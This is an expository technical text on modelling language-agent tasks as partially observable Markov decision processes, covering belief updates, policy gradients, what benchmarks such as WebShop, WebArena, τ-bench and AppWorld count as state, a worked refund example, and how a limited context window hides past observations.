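# Formalising language-agent tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes

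## Markov decision processes and the language-agent loop

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which it makes the next. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see that situation directly and must rely on incomplete signals about it. Control theorists and operations researchers developed both models decades before language models existed. POMDPs are now a common way to describe language agents, which are language models that act on something outside themselves by calling tools, running code or browsing the web.

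The description matters most for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to high rewards. The algorithm needs an exact account of what the model chose, the information it had when it chose, and the reward that followed.

### The loop

The loop begins with a task described in text. The model reads it and writes a response. Software around the model searches the response for a command it can run, such as a database query or a click on a link. It runs the command and returns the result as more text, such as a customer record, the contents of a page or an error message. The model then reads the task, its earlier response and the result, and writes another response. A turn is one response and the reply to it. An episode is a single attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent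 finishes or reaches a limit on turns. The record of an episode is a trajectory, and running the agent to produce one is a rollout.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) uses this loop to train models on text adventures, simulated household chores and software repair. The model writes its action as a string of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and closes it with an end marker. The environment does nothing until that marker arrives, then returns the next piece of text, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. The transcript therefore mixes the model's tokens with the environment's, and Wang and Ammanabrolu count only the model's tokens in the training loss. Whether one action is a token, a turn or the whole episode is a modelling choice, and the definitions of a decision process work with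 any of them.

### States and the Markov property

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four parts, (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The process is Markov because the current state and action carry everything relevant to what comes next:

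P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here t counts decisions. Someone who already knew sₜ and aₜ could study the whole past and predict no better.

The past can still matter, but only through what the state records of it. In the simulated shop that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built for *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, a customer may change a pending order only once. A state that listed the contents of each order, but not whether anyone had changed it, would break the Markov property, because the same request could succeed for one order and fail for another with an identical record. Adding a field that records whether the order has been changed would restore the property. The state therefore has to include everything in the environment that affects what happens next or the reward, whether or not the agent can see it.

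For an ordinary MDP, Kaelbling and colleagues allow the effects of an action to be highly unpredictable, but they assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. A language agent almost never knows this, since it sees the output of the query it ran and not the database behind it.

### Partial observability and belief

The partially observable model adds Ω, the set of observations, and O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has brought the environment to state s′. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count, the full model is

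(S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ)

One step runs like this. The environment is in state sₜ and the agent takes action aₜ. The environment moves to sₜ₊₁ with the probabilities in T, pays reward rₜ, and returns observation oₜ₊₁ with the probabilities in O. The agent never receives sₜ₊₁ itself. What it accumulates is a history,

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where o₁ is the task instruction. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, put past rewards into the history as well. For an agent that gets no reward until the episode is over, leaving them out loses nothing.

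The latest observation often lacks information the agent needs. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár et al., 2018), which presents a toolkit for generating text adventure games, gives the example of a player who faces a locked blue chest and needs to know whether they picked up a blue key some rooms ago. Remembering the game's reply may not be enough, because the game can print "taken" whether the player picks up a key or an apple. The player also has to remember the command, which is why the history contains actions as well as observations.

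A belief condenses the history into a probability for each state:

b(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

When the agent takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the environment is in each candidate state after the action. The factor O then weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

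Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. The agent starts with equal belief in each of the three non-goal squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east with the same observation, its belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Although the two observations were identical, the agent can now tell that it is probably at the eastern end.

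The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. Once an agent has computed it correctly, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its estimate of the state or raise its expected reward. A POMDP can therefore be turned into an MDP whose states are beliefs, and an optimal policy for that MDP is optimal for the original problem. This MDP is hard to solve because it has infinitely many states. Kaelbling and colleagues reported that even their own improved algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and a shop database is larger than that. For language agents, the belief is mostly a standard of comparison. It defines what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the history, while the model works from text that sometimes omits part of that history.

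Tracking belief also makes it possible to put a value on information. A POMDP has no separate category for looking things up, because most actions both change the world and reveal something about it. Opening an order page uses a turn and doesn't change the order, but it can still be the best available action if the change in belief leads to a better decision later.

### Policy, return, value and advantage

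A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. For a language agent the rule is the language model itself, with its trainable parameters written θ:

π(a | h) = P(aₜ = a | hₜ = h)

The return is the sum of rewards from a point onward, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards, which is finite when every episode ends. Kaelbling and colleagues note that discounting by γ gives the same expected total as summing undiscounted rewards in a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step.

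The value of a history is the return the policy can expect from there:

V(h) = E[Gₜ | hₜ = h]

The action value is the same expectation when the next action is fixed and the policy chooses all the later ones:

Q(h, a) = E[Gₜ | hₜ = h, aₜ = a]

The advantage is the difference, or how much better an action is than the policy's average at that point:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Suppose that from a given point in a task, an agent succeeds 60% of the time, but 75% of the time when its next action is to check the order history. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, checking has an advantage of 0.15. The other actions must have a negative advantage on average, because the average advantage over all actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, is always zero.

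*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines these quantities using a visible state s where the formulas above use a history h. The history can replace the state because it also has the Markov property. The next history is the current one plus an action and an observation, and the current history and chosen action determine the probabilities of that observation. However, a history never recurs within an episode and seldom recurs exactly across episodes, so one cannot fill in a table of values by visiting each history many times.

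### The policy gradient

Training looks for parameters θ that make the expected return J(θ) = E[G₁] as large as possible. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change in θ raises J fastest. Without discounting, it is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more probable. The advantage sets the size and sign of the update, so actions better than the policy's average become more likely and worse ones become less likely.

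The formula follows from writing out the probability of a trajectory. That probability is a long product: the chance of the starting state and instruction, then for each step the policy's probability for the action, the transition probability and the observation probability. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ. The environment's terms vanish from the gradient, which leaves

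∇J(θ) = E[ G₁ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

This makes the method usable on a website or a company's database, because one can run the agent, record what it did and add up the reward without knowing T or O. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for MDPs in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They point out the same convenience: although a change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits, the gradient contains no term for that effect. They trace the approach to REINFORCE, Ronald Williams's algorithm, which multiplies each term by the return the agent actually received.

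Two steps lead from G₁ to the advantage. First, an action cannot affect earlier rewards, so each action needs only the return from its own step onward. Second, subtracting a baseline that depends on the history but not on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because action probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. With V(h) as the baseline, the return minus the baseline equals the advantage in expectation.

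All these versions have the same expected value but vary by different amounts from one batch of episodes to the next. The total return of a long episode combines the effects of every action, so multiplying each term by it adds noise from all the other actions. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage instead gives almost the lowest variance possible, but that the true advantage is unknown and an algorithm has to estimate it. These algorithms use that estimate to handle credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each action contributed to the outcome.

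### From control theory to web agents

The mathematics of partial observability goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Operations researchers developed it further, and in 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues presented it to AI researchers as a theory of planning. Their opening example is a robot navigating an office building where many corridors look alike.

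The POMDP formalism came to language through text adventure games. In these games the program keeps track of a world, prints a description of part of it, and accepts typed commands. Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described such a game as a hidden state and a random function that turns the state into text. They trained their agent as though the text were the state of an ordinary MDP. This worked well enough in their games. In a fantasy world with up to 100 alternative descriptions per room, the agent learned to complete 96% of the quests, compared with 82% for an agent that ignored word order. The same approach would not work for the player with the blue chest, because the current room gives no clue about the key.

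In TextWorld, Côté and colleagues adopted the full partially observable model, citing the 1998 paper and giving each of the seven symbols a meaning in the game. The state is the position and condition of every room, object and character. The observation is the text that the game prints after a command. The agent builds each command one word at a time. Seven years later, Wang and Ammanabrolu used the same seven symbols for language models. Both papers use the word "state" loosely. The policy formula in TextWorld takes the hidden state as input, and Wang and Ammanabrolu explain in a footnote that they write "state" in their histories when they mean observations.

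Web benchmarks did the same with pages in place of rooms. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts 1.18 million real products into a simulated store and asks agents to buy one that matches a written request. It defines the task as a POMDP with an extra set for the instructions. Each product has hidden attributes that help determine the reward, a number from 0 to 1 that the agent receives only when it clicks "Buy". *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several kinds of website, where the agent acts on the request, the current page, and its past observations and actions. Its reward function takes the entire sequence of actions and states as input. This is broader than R(s, a), and it fits the standard definition only if the state also records whatever the function will check.

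τ-bench comes closest to ordinary office work. The agent can read and change a database only through tools, and it also talks to a customer, whom a second language model plays. The tools behave deterministically and the customer does not. Yao and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. Otherwise the reward is 0.

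### The refund example

A smaller task of the same kind can be worked through by hand. A customer has asked for a refund on an order, and an agent has four turns and a total of 1,000 tokens to handle the request.

| Turn | Tokens | Job | Reply from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | Find the customer | The customer's record |
| 2 | 200 | Read the order | "paid" or "refunded" |
| 3 | 400 | Issue the refund | Result of the command |
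| 4 | 100 | Reply to the customer | The episode ends |

With probability 0.3, a colleague refunded the order before the agent started. The agent does not know whether this has happened, and the tool it uses in turn 2 reads a cache that can be out of date. If a refund exists, the tool shows "refunded" with probability 0.8 and "paid" with probability 0.2. If no refund exists, it always shows "paid". An agent that sees "refunded" can therefore be certain that a refund exists, and should leave the order alone in turn 3. If it sees "paid", a refund may still exist, so issuing one could refund the order twice.

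The reward is 1 if the database ends with exactly one refund for the order and the agent has told the customer the truth, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives it only at the end of turn 4.

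## State and observation in tool and web environments

In the refund task, the state must record both whether a refund for the order exists and what is in the cache that the tool reads in turn 2. A state that leaves out the cache gives wrong probabilities as soon as the agent reads twice. Tool and web environments have many such details, so an exact test helps identify which ones the state must include.

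### A test for what belongs in the state

Let x and y be complete descriptions of an environment at two moments, leaving out only the random draws it has yet to make. A proposed state φ keeps some of the details and drops the rest. It is sufficient if, whenever φ(x) = φ(y), every action a satisfies

P(φₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | x, a) = P(φₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | y, a)

If two situations have the same state, the same action must lead to the same distribution of next states, observations and rewards. Checking a single step is enough because the same condition applies again at every later step until the episode ends. A single pair of situations that violates this condition shows that the state is missing relevant information.

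A state can pass the test and still include unnecessary details, such as the colour of the shop's logo. One can shrink the state by removing a detail and running the test again. Whether a detail can be removed depends on the task. A delivery address is irrelevant to a refund, unless the reward also checks that a confirmation letter went to the right place.

The state can omit a random draw that the environment makes afresh at each step, because T and O already include its probabilities. If the environment makes the draw once and reuses the result, the state should include that result.

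The state is easiest to define when it consists only of a database, as in *Agent World Model* (2026), a system that generates artificial environments for training. This is sufficient as long as the tools and the reward depend on nothing else. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with disturbed tools, needs a state that includes the user's intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the health of every service. A tool's code can be left out of the state if it is the same in every episode, because it is then part of the transition function T. If services can fail for several turns at a time, the state must include their condition.

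Files belong in the state because, like database rows, they affect the results of actions. For example, a command that runs a program's tests gives different results with different files in the working folder. The state also includes whatever a running program holds in memory, such as the variables in a Python session that stays open between turns.

Clicking "My orders" opens a list of orders if the customer is logged in, but a password form if the session has expired. The state must therefore include the account, its permissions and when the session expires. WebArena includes some of this variety through the user profiles that Zhou and colleagues created on each of its websites, which differ in role, permissions and past activity.

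Session expiry and rules about dates are both reasons to include a clock in the state. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, the same request succeeds on day 30 and fails on day 31. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, starts each task from a fixed snapshot of the phone and sets the phone's clock when the task depends on the time. In *ARE* (2025), a platform for building agent environments, both simulated events and the agent's tool calls change an app's contents, so the state also includes scheduled events, such as an email due in five minutes.

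A state can include a field for a rate limit and still be too coarse. Suppose a tool accepts ten calls in any 60 seconds, and the state records only whether the agent has reached the limit. That field has the same value for an agent with one call left and an agent with nine left. One more call brings only the first agent to its limit, so the field fails the test. The state needs the times of all calls in the last 60 seconds.

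Other users matter if they can change the same records. In the refund task, the colleague acts only before the episode starts, so the database already contains the effect. If the colleague could also act during the episode, T could include a fixed probability of this happening each turn. If that probability depended on whether the colleague had the ticket open, the state would have to include whether it was open. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, lets the simulated customer act on the world directly. In its telephone-support tasks, the customer can switch airplane mode on and off, so the state includes the phone's settings as well as the company's database and a log of every event. The paper models this as a decentralised POMDP, in which agent and customer each have their own actions and observations.

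An agent may share its environment with other copies of itself when training runs many attempts at the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a sandbox for business workflows, requires that these attempts share no database rows, cached tool results or side effects. If the agent refunds an order in a shared database during one attempt, the next attempt starts in a different state, and identical behaviour may earn a different reward.

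The remaining budget is part of the state, but it is easy to forget because it belongs to the software that runs the agent. With the same records and files, an agent can look something up before it acts if it has two turns left, but not if it has one. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for agents, includes the maximum number of turns in its definition of the process. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had 30 turns per task in training and 50 in evaluation, and failed if they ran out of turns or filled a context of 32,000 tokens before marking the task complete. After 29 unfinished turns, the same records therefore meant near-certain failure in training but a reasonable chance of success in evaluation. An agent can count the turns it has used from its history, but it cannot work out how many remain unless it is told the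 limit.

### What four benchmarks count as state

The WebShop, WebArena and τ-bench papers each define a state. AppWorld, another widely used environment, simulates nine everyday applications, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. *ProST* (2025), which trains small models on AppWorld, reports that the applications offer 457 API functions and store 370,000 rows in 101 database tables. The agent acts by writing Python code that calls these functions. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), which also trains agents in AppWorld, describes the environment's state as the database together with the Python session.

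| Benchmark | State | Observation | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | The current web page, which is a search, results, item or item-detail page | The page and the instruction, as HTML or simplified text | The purchased product's type, hidden attributes, options and price |
| WebArena | Whatever the websites' code works with, including databases and page contents | The address, the open tabs and the content of the tab in focus | The agent's answer, or the states along the way |
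| AppWorld | The applications' database and the Python session | The output of the agent's code, or an error trace | Tests on the final database |
| τ-bench | The shop's or airline's database, plus the customer's instruction and conversation | A tool's output or the customer's message | The final database and the agent's messages |

WebShop has the narrowest state. Two shoppers on the same page with different instructions can earn different rewards for clicking "Buy". Yao and colleagues define the reward as a function of only the state and the action, so the state must include the instruction for their definition to pass the test. The state needs no separate field for a product's hidden attributes. The catalogue never changes, so the product on the page determines them, even though the agent cannot see them.

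WebArena defines its state space abstractly, as everything the websites' code works with, which covers almost anything that could matter. The observation is much smaller. It excludes the contents of background tabs, and an optional setting limits the page to what would fit on a screen. The environment also numbers the elements of each page, so an agent can click on "1582" instead of giving coordinates. The same command then does different things on different pages, so the current numbering is also part of the state.

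*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* defines the state in AppWorld as the initial state of the environment, the task prompt and all the tokens so far. The state doesn't need to include the current database contents if code execution is deterministic, because the initial contents and the code the agent has run determine them.

Yao and colleagues divide τ-bench's state between the database and the customer. Neither the agent nor the customer sees the database directly. The customer doesn't see the agent's tool calls, and the agent doesn't see the customer's instruction.

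### Three meanings of "state"

Textbooks usually introduce reinforcement learning with an agent that observes the full state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, has the environment give the agent the state at each step and introduces partial observability later as a complication. Papers on language agents adopted algorithms written in this notation, but they use the symbol *s* for three different things.

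*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training agents on web, game and search tasks, first uses "state" to mean the hidden environment. It defines separate sets of states and observations, and a deterministic function that turns a state and an action into the next state. This matches the standard POMDP. However, its policy formula conditions on the state, π(· | sₖ), which would require the agent to see the hidden state. In the pseudocode, the environment returns some text under the name "state", and the program adds it to the conversation. The formula is correct if one reads sₖ as the history.

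"State" can also mean the latest observation. *EnvRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its problem a POMDP but lists only states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. The state sₜ is the text that the agent receives at step t. The policy conditions on the whole history, so the agent can still use earlier information, but the transition formula P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) assumes that the latest text and action are enough to predict the next text.

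EnvRL relies on that assumption in training, since one of its two extra objectives trains the model to predict the next text from the current text and action. In the refund task, this prediction cannot be exact, because the text that follows a refund command after "paid" may depend on whether a refund already exists, which "paid" does not indicate. The most accurate prediction is an average over both cases, which can still help the model learn. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters and the training algorithm GRPO, the two extra objectives raised success on WebShop from 56.8% to 67.0%, and on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld from 72.8% to 77.4%. Dropping the next-text objective lowered success by 5.5 points in ALFWorld but only 1 point in WebShop. These gains show that predicting text helps, but they provide little evidence about whether the latest text is a state.

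The remaining meaning of "state" is the prompt or history. *Turn-PPO*, a training method that treats each complete response as one action, defines the state as all previous turns plus the newest message from the environment (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). This definition requires no assumption about what the latest page contains, because the state includes everything the agent has seen. It does assume that the model's input holds the whole history, which often stops being true in long tasks.

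The difference matters when one paper borrows a formula from another. A critic that takes "the state" as input could be receiving the entire database, one page or a long transcript, and its predictions would differ accordingly. Only the database would include a refund hidden from the agent.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, avoid much of the confusion by dividing the state into two parts:

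sₜ = (sₜᴱ, sₜᴴ)

The environment part of the state, sᴱ, contains databases, workspace files and tools. The interaction part, sᴴ, contains the instruction, the observations returned so far and the agent's own output. The policy takes only sᴴ as input. At the end, a Python script reads both parts and gives a reward of 1 if every condition holds, and 0 otherwise.

The refund task needs both parts for the same reason. sᴱ shows whether the database ends with exactly one refund, but checking whether the agent told the customer the truth requires comparing sᴱ with a message in sᴴ. If two episodes end with the same database but the agent lied to the customer in only one, their rewards differ, so the state must include what the agent said. This record differs from the prompt because it remains true even if the agent's context no longer holds it.

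The split also shows that the same environment can produce different observations. Li and colleagues compare agents that call tools one at a time and receive every result as text with agents that write programs. A program can call many tools and keep the results in variables, and the agent sees only what the program prints. The tools and databases are identical in both setups. Li and colleagues roughly doubled the size of the environment three times. As it grew, the share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 0.95 to 0.42 with direct calls but stayed above 0.90 with programs. The comparison favours programs, because it includes only tasks that the same model had already solved that way at least once in eight tries. But it shows that a model's success can depend heavily on which parts of an unchanged environment reach it as text.

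ProgAgent's list omits the variables that one program leaves behind for the next. Under the test, these variables belong in the state, because the result of a command to print a total depends on the total's value. They fit better in the environment part than in the interaction part, because the agent may never have seen their values.

### The process over histories

As the definitions of value and advantage already assumed, an agent that cannot see the state can treat its problem as fully observed by using its history instead. The history h determines the belief b, and the probability of the next observation follows from it:

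P(o | h, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a)

The expected reward is likewise an average over the possible states:

R̄(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Both quantities depend only on h and a, so they define an ordinary MDP whose states are histories. The agent has access to its full history if nothing has dropped out of its context.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) uses this construction for a practical reason. The hidden state of a company's digital workspace may include millions of files, service settings and logs, which would not fit into a model's context even if the agent had permission to read them all. A model that predicts the next observation from the history does not need to represent the full workspace.

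The construction replaces each hidden fact with a probability, so the fact itself stays hidden. Suppose the agent has found the customer and read "paid" in two episodes, but the order has already been refunded in only one of them. The histories are identical, so the policy must choose its next action with the same probabilities in both. If it issues the refund command, the order that was already refunded is refunded a second time.

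A history therefore does not qualify as a state, since the same action can have different results in two situations with the same history. It satisfies the Markov property only on average over the situations that could have produced it, weighted by the belief. This is enough to define values, advantages and policy gradients over histories, but not to predict what will happen to a particular order.

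A formalisation can also easily overstate how predictable the process over histories is. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that draw several candidate actions each turn and let a second model pick one. The paper explicitly defines its MDP over the complete history rather than the underlying environment. It also assumes deterministic transitions, but notes that background processes, or two programs editing the same file, could break this assumption.

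Hidden information can also break the assumption, even if every tool is deterministic. In the refund task, an agent about to read the order would still face a 0.76 chance of "paid" and a 0.24 chance of "refunded", because it doesn't know which state the episode started in. Bhandari and colleagues ran their experiments on command-line tasks. The assumption is reasonable there if each task always starts from the same files, since repeating the same commands should produce the same text. It would fail for a customer-service agent whose customers send the same request about orders in different states.

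### What the agent should believe after "paid"

A refund already exists with probability 0.3, and the tool misses it 20% of the time, so the total probability of "paid" is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.06 + 0.70 = 0.76

and Bayes' rule gives

P(refund exists | "paid") = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 0.079

When an order shows "paid", the agent can probably issue a refund, but about one in thirteen such orders has already been refunded.

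Now suppose that the command in turn 2 reads the order twice and both readings are "paid". If the readings were independent, with a fresh 20% chance of error each time, the probability of an existing refund would fall to

(0.3 × 0.2²) / (0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7) = 0.012 / 0.712 ≈ 0.017

But both readings come from the same cache. If it was out of date for the first reading, it is out of date for the second, so an agent that has seen "paid" once is certain to see it again. The second reading therefore adds no information, and the probability of an existing refund stays at 0.079. An agent that treated repeated readings as independent would wrongly lower this probability each time. After ten readings, its estimate would be about one in 23 million, when the correct figure is still about one in thirteen.

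The mistake comes from an incomplete state. If the state contains only the database, two situations in which a refund exists count as the same, although one cache shows "refunded" and the other shows "paid". The same read command gives different results in each, so the state fails the test. For a single reading one can treat the difference as noise in O. For two readings one cannot, because the noise repeats itself. The state has to include what the cache contains:

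| Database | Cache | Probability before reading | Probability after "paid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | "paid" | 0.70 | 0.921 |
| Refund | "paid" | 0.06 | 0.079 |
| Refund | "refunded" | 0.24 | 0 |

With this state, the tool is deterministic. Reading "paid" rules out the last row and rescales the probabilities of the others, and a second reading adds no information. If the cache refreshed itself every ten minutes, the time of the next refresh would also be part of the state, and waiting would become a useful action.

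These probabilities limit what any agent can achieve. If everything else goes right, the best plan is to leave the order alone after "refunded" and issue a refund after "paid". This plan fails only when a refund exists and the cache hides it, so it succeeds with probability 0.94. An agent that could see the database would always succeed. A second, independent reading would raise the limit to 0.988, since both readings would mislead the agent only 1.2% of the time. The second reading would therefore increase expected reward by up to 0.048. Reading the same cache again would not increase it.

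Language agents don't normally calculate a belief like this. *PABU* (2026), which trains a model to keep a short written account of its progress, points out that in practice nobody knows the environment's dynamics or the ideal rule for turning a history into a belief. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) instead uses a separate program, which applies Bayes' rule to a POMDP of the environment and gives the language model the resulting probabilities as its only information for each decision. In the refund task, this program would compute 0.079 if the POMDP included the cache, but 0.017 after two readings if the POMDP left it out, even with correct arithmetic.

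How an agent records an observation also affects its later decisions. "The tool showed 'paid'" is true in both remaining rows of the table, while "no refund exists" is true in only one. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for storing conclusions like the second, because they record an uncertain inference as fact and the agent cannot recover the uncertainty when it makes later decisions.

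### Hard cases

One WebShop instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. WebShop represents the weather and sole requirements as the attribute labels "waterproof" and "soft sole". If the product is of the right type, the two labels, the colour and the price are each worth a quarter of the reward. The agent can read a product's title and description but never sees its labels. If it buys sneakers that lack the "waterproof" label but meet the other three conditions, it earns 0.75 and cannot tell from the page why it lost the rest.

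How the agent should handle a hidden field depends on whether any action can reveal it. If the item page has no information about rain, the agent can open the page with the full description. In WebArena, it can scroll down or switch to another tab. The field is then hidden only until the agent uses a turn to look, and the agent must decide whether the information is worth the turn. No action reveals the label, however. Yao and colleagues found the labels by extracting characteristic two-word phrases from product texts and removing the poor ones by hand, so a description that expresses the same quality in other words may have no matching label. The agent can only estimate the probability of a label from the text. In both cases the field affects the reward, so the state must determine the field's value.

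In one τ-bench task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under her private instruction, which the agent does not see, she prefers whichever option saves her the most money if she can do only one, and she wants to know both amounts. To earn the full reward, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

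Another customer could open with the same message about an identical order but prefer the exchange. The right action would then differ even though the database and the conversation were the same. The preference is therefore part of the state, and *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) lists the simulated user's goal as part of the hidden state in τ²-Bench for this reason. The agent can tell the two cases apart by asking the customer. If it processes the exchange without asking, it uses up the order's only change and cannot correct a mistake.

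This analysis works only if the goal exists before the agent asks about it. Yao and colleagues noticed that if an instruction doesn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer may name a different one in each run, which leaves the database in a different final state. The preference is then drawn at random when the customer answers, and a fixed answer key will mark some correct episodes as failures. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until each allowed only one outcome, and checked each retail task with more than 40 trial runs. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) adds simulated users to AppWorld and defines what each one knows. Its 516 tasks involve missing necessary details, impossible requests or the need for the user's approval, and the best agent tested completed 48.6% of them.

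An error message can leave the agent uncertain about the state. Suppose the agent issues the refund in turn 3 and receives "request timed out". The refund may have gone through before the connection failed, or the command may never have reached the payment system. These are different states with the same history, and issuing the refund again would be right only if the first command never arrived.

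Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, built this situation into twelve tasks that require changing something. The first attempt at the change returns an ambiguous status. In one version of each task the change has taken effect, and in the other it has not. Fifteen open-weight models attempted every version once, which gives 180 episodes for each:

| Version | Completed |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
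| Ambiguous reply, change took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, change did not take effect | 14 of 180 |

The ambiguous message did almost no harm when the change had worked, but completions fell by four fifths when it had not, probably because the models mostly carried on as if the command had succeeded. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the message appeared, Zhu and colleagues found neither a successful check of the affected record nor a successful second attempt. They carried out this analysis after seeing the results. The models also varied widely in ability. Two completed 22 of the benchmark's 24 tasks in their normal versions, and three completed none. The figures may not carry over to stronger models, but any agent would face the same difficulty, because it cannot tell from the message alone which version of the task it is in.

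In the refund task, if a timed-out command takes effect half the time, stopping and retrying each succeed with probability 0.5. Checking first would show whether the refund went through, but the agent has only turn 4 left and needs it to reply to the customer. One more turn would nearly double its chance of success, provided that it checked the payment record directly, because the tool from turn 2 might still show "paid" from a cache written before the refund. If the refund command accepted a reference number and ignored repeats with the same number, the agent could send it again and get the same outcome whether or not the first attempt had worked.

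## How a limited context window hides the past

In the examples so far, such as a refund behind an outdated cache or a product's hidden label, the environment never showed the agent the missing fact. An agent can also lack a fact that the environment did show it. A language model's context window limits how many tokens it can read in one call, and the text of a long task can exceed that limit. The software that runs the agent must then drop or shorten some of the text, and the model makes its next decision without the removed details.

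An agent that has never observed a fact needs a new observation, but when an observed fact drops out of the context, the software has to preserve it or give the agent a way to retrieve it.

Even a document that never changes can become partially observed in this way. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) had a model read scientific papers in pieces of 500 tokens and answer questions afterwards. Every word passed through the model's context, but the model could carry only a 500-token summary from one piece to the next, so by the end most of the paper was hidden from it.

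Suppose the software rewrites the context after turn 2 of the refund task, naming the customer and the order but leaving out the status. In turn 3 the agent again assigns a probability of 0.3 that a refund exists. Its best plan is to issue the refund every time, which is right in 70% of episodes.

| What the agent has in turn 3 | Best plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The database itself | Issue only if no refund exists | 100% |
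| The tool's reading | Issue only after "paid" | 94% |
| Neither | Always issue | 70% |

The outdated cache causes a loss of 6 points, and the lost reading causes a loss of another 24. All 24 are lost in episodes where the tool showed "refunded". When the tool showed "paid", an agent that has forgotten the reading still issues the refund, as it would with the reading in its context.

### The context as a function of the history

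Let cₜ be the context at decision t. It is a function of the history:

cₜ = f(hₜ)

*MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to recover from failures, uses such a function to represent truncation, summaries and retrieval from memory. The environment's states, transitions, observations and rewards stay the same, but the agent is restricted to policies of the form π(a | f(h)). If f maps two histories to the same context, the agent must choose each action with the same probability after both. The best restricted policy can match the best policy over full histories but cannot outperform it.

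Dropping text is harmless if the dropped text no longer matters. As *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the requirement, what the agent carries forward only has to preserve the differences between histories that affect future outcomes. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give exact conditions for an agent that updates its context step by step:

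cₜ₊₁ = φ(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

For every history h with context c, and every action a, there must be functions r̂ and P̂ such that

E[r | h, a] = r̂(c, a)

P(c′ | h, a) = P̂(c′ | c, a)

An agent loses no expected reward by acting on its context instead of the full history if the context predicts both the reward and the next context as well as the full history does. The belief meets both conditions, but a window of recent turns generally does not.

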